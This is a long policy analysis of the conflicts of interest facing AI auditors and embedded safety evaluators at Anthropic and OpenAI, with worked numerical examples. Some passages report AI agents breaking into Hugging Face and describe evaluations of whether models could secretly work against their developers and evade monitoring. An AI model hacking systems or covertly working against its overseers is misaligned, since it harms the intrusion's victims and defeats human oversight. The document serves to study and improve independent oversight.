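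According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 relies more on disclosure, including disclosure of an evaluator's financial dependence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money from others, and states in its public reports which arrangement applied. It also gives developers no financial or organisational control over its work. An evaluator that recovers only its costs makes no profit when a contract is renewed, but it may still need the income to keep its staff. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also proposes that evaluators flag potential conflicts of interest.

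Breaking the Illinois rules may be cheap, even where the rules are clear. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company that must have an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. A company may worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### Job offers and reputations

California's AB 1405 has the broadest wording on conflicts of interest. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters, the bill disqualifies anyone with a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably seem likely to compromise her independence. Like the accountants' test of independence in appearance, the rule depends on what a reasonable outsider would think. It could cover a former job, a friendship or the hope of a new contract. But an auditor who wants the work will probably be the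 first to judge whether her own interests are serious enough to disqualify her.

The digest also describes a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in the audit. The ban ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there soon afterwards. A version of the bill in LegiList's *AB 1405* had a rule about auditors whom the company had employed in the previous 12 months. The Illinois audit provisions contain no cooling-off period, either for auditors who want to join the company or for former employees who want to audit it.

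Neither Illinois nor California has a specific rule for an auditor who approved the same company last year, or who has campaigned for or against its technology, but both give auditors some reason to be accurate. In Illinois the lead auditor must sign the report, and Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that signatures improved results in financial auditing. California's agency must prepare procedures for suspending an organisation over misrepresentations in its reports or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind, which makes it easier for a reviewer to admit that an earlier verdict was wrong.

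This table compares the two states' laws with AEF-1, as SecureBio and Brundage and colleagues describe it.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; audits compulsory from 2028 | Enacted; no company has to hire a designated organisation under SB 813 | Voluntary standard |
| Competence | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with safety experts | Expert staff and proposed methods, which the state examines | Evaluator chooses its methods and reports inadequate access |
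| Contingent fees | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Renewal and choice of reviewer | Company chooses; no limit on renewal | No specific limit in SB 813; general rules on conflicts | Disclosure of financial dependence |
| Other business | Probably banned, depending on the meaning of "financial interest" | Barred if likely to impair independence | Disclosure |
| Equity | Banned between company and audit firm; unclear for staff | Barred if likely to impair independence | Disclosure |
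| Career moves | No rule | No job-seeking with the company during the audit | Disclosure of potential conflicts |
| Reputation | No rule on earlier verdicts; lead auditor signs | No specific rule on earlier verdicts; state can suspend a designation | SecureBio publishes corrections |

Illinois has the firmest rule on ownership, but California's wording can cover more kinds of stake. Both states let the company choose its reviewer. Part of the reform in Gujarat was to give that choice to someone else.

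### The limits that Brundage and colleagues propose

Brundage and colleagues would fill several of these gaps by setting stricter rules for the lead auditor than for everyone else on the audit. The lead auditor, who is responsible for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions, should own no direct equity in the AI company. She should also disclose indirect interests, such as units in a fund that owns the company's shares. The others should disclose any equity they hold, but could still take part.

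The distinction exists because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Indirect holdings are even more common, because some of the companies or their owners are in stock market indices that ordinary pension funds track. Brundage and colleagues say that the rules for such cases still need work.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on one client for a material share of their revenue. The benchmark in other fields is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few companies.

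The usual limits would be hard to meet for a hypothetical firm that audits three frontier AI companies for $2 million each and wants to keep each client within them.

| Limit for one client | Total revenue the firm needs | Revenue needed from other work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $14 million |
| 15% | $13.3 million | $7.3 million |
| 25% | $8 million | $2 million |

A large accounting firm could easily meet the 10% limit, but a specialist would have to find more than twice as much work outside frontier AI as inside it. A strict limit could therefore favour firms with less technical expertise. Specialists could earn more by working for smaller AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but some of those companies may depend on the frontier developers for models or investment. A limit on each client also wouldn't prevent three clients of equal size from sharing an interest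 in lenient auditing.

A long cooling-off period for former employees may also be impractical in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring recent former employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task rather than as lead auditors. A former employee could check how a company filters its training data, for example, while someone else decides what the result means for the audit.

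A lead auditor could sign the report while a subcontractor with a conflict of interest did all the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people could evade other rules in the same way and that requiring a signature may discourage it. They also propose disclosing and justifying every departure from the usual rules, and keeping a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

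They also want progress on other payment models by the end of 2026, because a ban on contingent fees doesn't remove the auditor's stake in having its contract renewed.

Some of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that assess or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain from a larger market for audits, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about how much auditing the industry needs. However, limits on equity and on dependence on one client would also restrict auditors.

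### Whether any qualified reviewer is free of stakes

One objection to all these rules is that everyone qualified to review frontier AI has something to gain or lose from the verdict. The people who know the systems best have usually worked for the companies, own shares in them or might want a job there. Others have built their careers on warning about the technology. If a client excludes them all, it may be left with reviewers who don't know enough to check the company's claims.

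Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack formal audit experience or the institutional independence the Act requires. The firm advises AI companies to start looking for auditors now, which is sensible but means they may form relationships with their future auditors well before the first audit.

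Almost nobody meets the definition in full, as the objection says, but stakes vary widely in size. A rule could therefore ignore those too small to matter, which accountants call immaterial. Suppose one reviewer has a £100,000 pension with 5% of it in an AI company, and another is a former employee with £2 million of the company's shares. If both expect a rejection to lower the share price by 10%, the first expects to lose £500 and the second £200,000.

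If a wrong approval costs each reviewer £900,000 and a wrong rejection costs her £100,000, then in the threshold model a reviewer with no stake would approve a system she thought less than 10% likely to be unsafe. The pension raises the first reviewer's threshold to 10.05%, while the shares raise the second's to 30%. Treating the two reviewers alike would be unreasonable, and the first could well be the best person available.

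A materiality threshold works less well for stakes that no one can put a dollar value on, such as friendship or the hope of a job. The threshold also depends on how much a reviewer would lose from a wrong verdict, which outsiders can only guess. Small stakes can also add up, so a client should look at the total. Anthropic's exclusion of "major" conflicts is a loose version of this approach, in which the company under review decides what is major. A public body should make that decision, preferably before anyone knows which reviewers the decision will exclude. Illinois could start by defining "financial interest", since a literal reading might exclude an audit firm over a trivial holding in an index fund.

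Setting different rules for different roles can allow people whose stakes are too large for them to lead a review to still contribute to it. A former employee with unsold shares could explain how the company's systems work, suggest tests and answer questions, while the lead auditor reaches the verdict. Cochrane similarly lets trial authors help with a review but not judge their own trials.

Even a narrow technical task can decide the verdict. When METR reviewed OpenAI's tests, a small error in one biology test could have changed whether a model counted as "High" risk. If a subcontractor with OpenAI shares had run that test, having someone else sign the report would have helped little. Clients should therefore restrict each role according to how much it can affect the verdict, rather than by job title, and have another expert reproduce the most important results.

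Separating the roles creates a further difficulty if a lead auditor with no shares cannot follow her subcontractors' analysis. She is then like the retired judge in the railway example, except that she depends on experts with shares instead of on the developer, so she needs enough expertise to challenge them. Brundage and colleagues suggest partnerships between large professional services firms and specialist AI assessors. Such a partnership could combine auditing experience with technical knowledge, but the specialists should have a right to publish their disagreement if the lead auditor overrules them.

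Governments could instead pay to train more reviewers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers monitor whether there are enough qualified auditors and consider training programmes if there are too few. New reviewers would have no shares left over from working at the companies and no former colleagues there. With public funding, they also would not owe their training to a company they might have to rule against.

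Training is slow, however, and the companies may hire the graduates. Suppose a government trains 30 reviewers a year and a quarter of all its trained reviewers leave each year. It would have 30 reviewers in the first year and about 53 in the second, eventually levelling off at 120. If half left each year, it would never have more than 60. Trainees would also need to practise on real frontier systems, so the companies or a government laboratory would have to provide access. A reviewer who hopes to join an AI company after a few years would have a career stake almost from the start, unless her pay and prospects as a reviewer were good enough to keep her.

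The first compulsory audits in Illinois are about 15 months away, so a training programme started now could supply few of the reviewers for them. Defining material interests and setting stricter rules for the people who can decide the verdict would help those audits more. Neither measure would work for long without new reviewers, because companies and audit firms could keep citing the shortage to justify exceptions. Public funding for training should therefore begin before they start doing so, and each exception should expire when a qualified reviewer with a smaller stake becomes available.

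## Outside evaluators inside AI companies since September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to let outside evaluators in, though the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's, so they can watch it train a model instead of testing the finished product a few days before release. Both companies have promised this voluntarily, on terms they negotiate with evaluators they choose.

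### The promises of September 2026

The promises came after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices, and their report showed how large the attack had been.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. As a first step, he proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees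 question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes its three minimum conditions, which amount to these:

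- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluating organisation.
- The organisation has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The ownership condition mainly concerns organisational separation, while the other two limit stakes in the verdict. A company could meet all three and still choose its evaluator, pay it an ordinary fee and decide whether to invite it back. The letter also calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. By October more than 200 researchers had signed it.

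President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But the one-page accord doesn't say how the reviews should work, so a company could hire almost any outside firm and claim to have kept its promise.

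### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, on the day of the researchers' letter. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic explains in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture understands how businesses and governments use AI in practice. That knowledge should help Faculty see how a model might fail in a bank or a hospital. It is less obviously useful for detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, a problem that Anthropic later said evaluators must understand.

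Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the work was important and urgent, that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. The urgency is a fair reason for paying directly, since rival companies could take a long time to agree on a pooled fund. Meanwhile, Accenture has the usual financial interest in keeping a client.

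Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If Accenture spends an average of $200 million a year building this business, it will need AI companies to keep buying evaluations, and few companies build frontier models. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can look for other clients and Anthropic for other evaluators.

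Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a larger stake. In 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large organisations adopt Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and that the companies would sell joint products and invest together in a centre to design more.

Accenture could lose money from a harsh report even if Anthropic never punished it, because customers might lose confidence in Claude. Suppose its joint business with Anthropic earns Accenture $100 million a year in profit, and a report of serious safety problems would cut that profit by 20% for two years. Accenture would then have a $40 million stake in a favourable verdict. Paying for evaluations from a pooled fund wouldn't remove that stake, because the profit comes from Claude's customers.

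Accenture probably fails the open letter's condition on other commercial business, because a dedicated business group with 30,000 trained staff is hard to call insignificant. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture does have a reason to report accurately, because its many other clients would be angry if it had approved an unsafe model they were using. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Accenture could help by separating Faculty's evaluators from the managers who sell Claude, but the evaluators' employer would still gain from those sales.

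### METR at Anthropic

A month later, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. The company's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet this standard more easily than the one in the researchers' letter, because a consulting company that large doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive but can still have a lot of money at stake.

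Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

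Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer experts can check the team's reasoning.

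METR's experience makes it one of the strongest candidates on competence, but no evaluator has a fully reliable method. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the test settings.

METR also has a smaller financial stake than Accenture. Donations fund it, and it refuses payment from AI companies. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

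That reply answers only part of the criticism. An investor in Anthropic need not be an executive there, and friendships don't involve funding. An investor's donation matters more if it is large. A donor who provides 2% of METR's budget has little influence over it, but METR would find it much harder to upset one who provides 40%. Outsiders could judge this best if they knew which large donors also owned shares in AI companies. Personal ties are harder to deal with because so few people work in the field.

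METR's record is some evidence that it will publish awkward findings. On 5 November, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The research had begun before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it.

However, Anthropic may have partly welcomed this finding. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

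Readers could not fully check those conclusions. "We redacted a lot", McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the missing material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason may well be good, but the less evidence readers can see, the more they have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

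### Fear of losing access

A reviewer who takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to do her work. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that its work on unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with those companies. METR uses the free access for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

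An evaluator that wants to keep its access to an AI company has a stake in its verdict, much like a contractor hoping for renewal. For example, a nonprofit might be willing to pay $2 million for another year inside the company. If it has a 90% chance of keeping its access after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one, a mild report is worth 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000, more to it than a harsh one. It has this stake even if the company hasn't paid or threatened it. Access can also be harder to replace than money, because an evaluator that loses a fee can look for another client, but only Anthropic can let it study Anthropic's unreleased models.

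The open letter's condition on payment also requires an evaluator to refuse any "other reward" that depends on its findings. Further access would count as such a reward if a company gave it only to evaluators whose reports it liked. But outsiders would find this hard to prove, because the company could always give another reason for ending an evaluator's access.

An evaluator who cares about safety may fear losing access more than one who cares only about money, because she believes her future reviews will prevent accidents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how this can affect a report. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the investigators ended up spending six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

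METR and Redwood said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

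The investigators' disclosure is unusually candid, and it doesn't show that their conclusions were wrong. They wanted to protect future investigations rather than gain anything for themselves, which the National Academies committee might call a conflict of obligation. But that motive gives a reviewer a reason to be lenient, just as wanting another contract does. A developer could exploit this by seeming reluctant to invite anyone again.

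Developers can also limit how much time evaluators have. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but received four. The AEF-1 standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses to work in four days may get no access.

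Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away for writing a harsh report, and voluntary arrangements lack this protection. A law that gave evaluators a similar right of access would remove most of their stake in the verdict, provided the companies couldn't choose which evaluators received it.

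### Control over publication

Until recently, evaluators often needed an AI company's approval before publishing a report. OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. When METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

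A company that can veto publication can mislead readers without editing any report. If evaluators write 60 favourable reports and 40 unfavourable, and companies block half of the unfavourable reports, 75% of the 80 published reports will be favourable. An evaluator who expects a company to block a harsh report may also soften it, reasoning that a mild warning is better than none.

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October, despite their promises in September. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The companies feared that evaluators might take their trade secrets to competitors. But the same information can be valuable to a competitor and necessary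 for judging a model's risks.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacted confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

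One measure under discussion was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but the evaluator would depend on a single company and have no other to compare it with. Another was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which could make other employees less frank with the evaluators. A longer wait before an evaluator's staff could join one of the company's competitors might protect some of the same secrets with less harm to the review.

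The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October divide evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only third-tier evaluator, has employee-like access and publication rights similar to the second tier's.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This prevents an unfavourable report from disappearing unnoticed and makes an unjustified redaction more embarrassing for Anthropic, even though readers still can't see the evidence.

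SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio may therefore have a stake in its verdict, even if nobody intends these benefits as a reward. Anthropic could reduce this stake by publishing criteria for granting them that don't depend on whether a review was favourable.

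### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The access is narrower than Altman promised in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

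Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also describes the terms. The table's last column is an inference from those terms.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Possible stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | "Agreed access", for a narrower study than METR had proposed | Future access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Future access and any fee |
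| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Future access and any fee |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Future access, any fee and self-review |

In its 2025 account of its outside testing, OpenAI says it offers all its assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and that the payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline, and METR takes no fees from AI companies. If OpenAI has kept this policy, the other three may be earning money from the company they assess. That would still meet the open letter's condition on payment, but they would have a stake in being hired again.

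Goodfire could also end up reviewing its own advice. Its work is meant to help OpenAI debug its models and improve their alignment, and ITPro reports that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make the models safer, but Goodfire might recommend a change to the training and later have to judge whether the change worked. OpenAI could ask one of the other assessors to make that judgement.

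In many cases, OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which employees the team interviews. It could keep out a competent critic, or choose interviewees who know little about a problem. A researcher who hopes to work on the next assessment also has a reason not to annoy the company that will approve the team.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

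Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee's tip can still help the team decide which records to examine, but OpenAI may also control access to those records.

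Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' narrow access. Only two of the four seemed to her to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The four do receive valuable material, including source code, training data and model versions from different stages of training. With these, a skilled assessor could find faults the company had missed, even if she couldn't judge its safety practices as a whole.

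### The dismissals at OpenAI

About six weeks before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real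 reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

The third employee, Jasmine Wang, gave a different account. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she said she could still access because of earlier work. She too thought the company's explanations did not make sense.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement to NPR, it said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. It also said it agreed with the recommendations the three made in a letter to its safety leadership, including one to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

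Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who has leaked secrets, and may have good reasons not to publish the details. But other employees who believe the two men's account may avoid evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is true. The three warned that their dismissals were already having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

### How employees' fears change the evidence

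The two-part definition requires the reviewer to have no stake in the verdict, but she depends on employees who have stakes of their own. Suppose ten employees know of a serious problem with a model, and each has a 30% chance of telling her, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one tells her is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If fear reduces each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

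She then learns much less from silence. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20% chance of such a problem, and nobody mentions one. She should lower her estimate to 0.7% if the employees feel safe, but only to 13% if they are afraid. Under the 10% approval threshold used earlier, a reviewer with no stake would approve the model in the first case and reject it in the second. If she doesn't know that the employees are afraid, she will mistake a 13% risk for a 0.7% risk and approve the model.

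Lists of approved interviewees can add to employees' fears, because the company knows who has spoken to the evaluator and can often guess who told her what. Documents and computer records are less affected by these fears, so she should rely on them where she can. But she may need an employee to tell her that a record exists, or that someone has left part of it out.

With a written rule on what they may share with an evaluator, employees would know what they could safely say, and the company could still punish genuine leaks. The rule would be more credible if a dismissed employee could get written reasons and appeal to someone outside the company, as employees in US aviation can. Until such a rule exists, an evaluator could publish how many employees she interviewed, who chose them and whether they could speak to her in private. Readers could then better judge how much weight to give the absence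 of reported problems.
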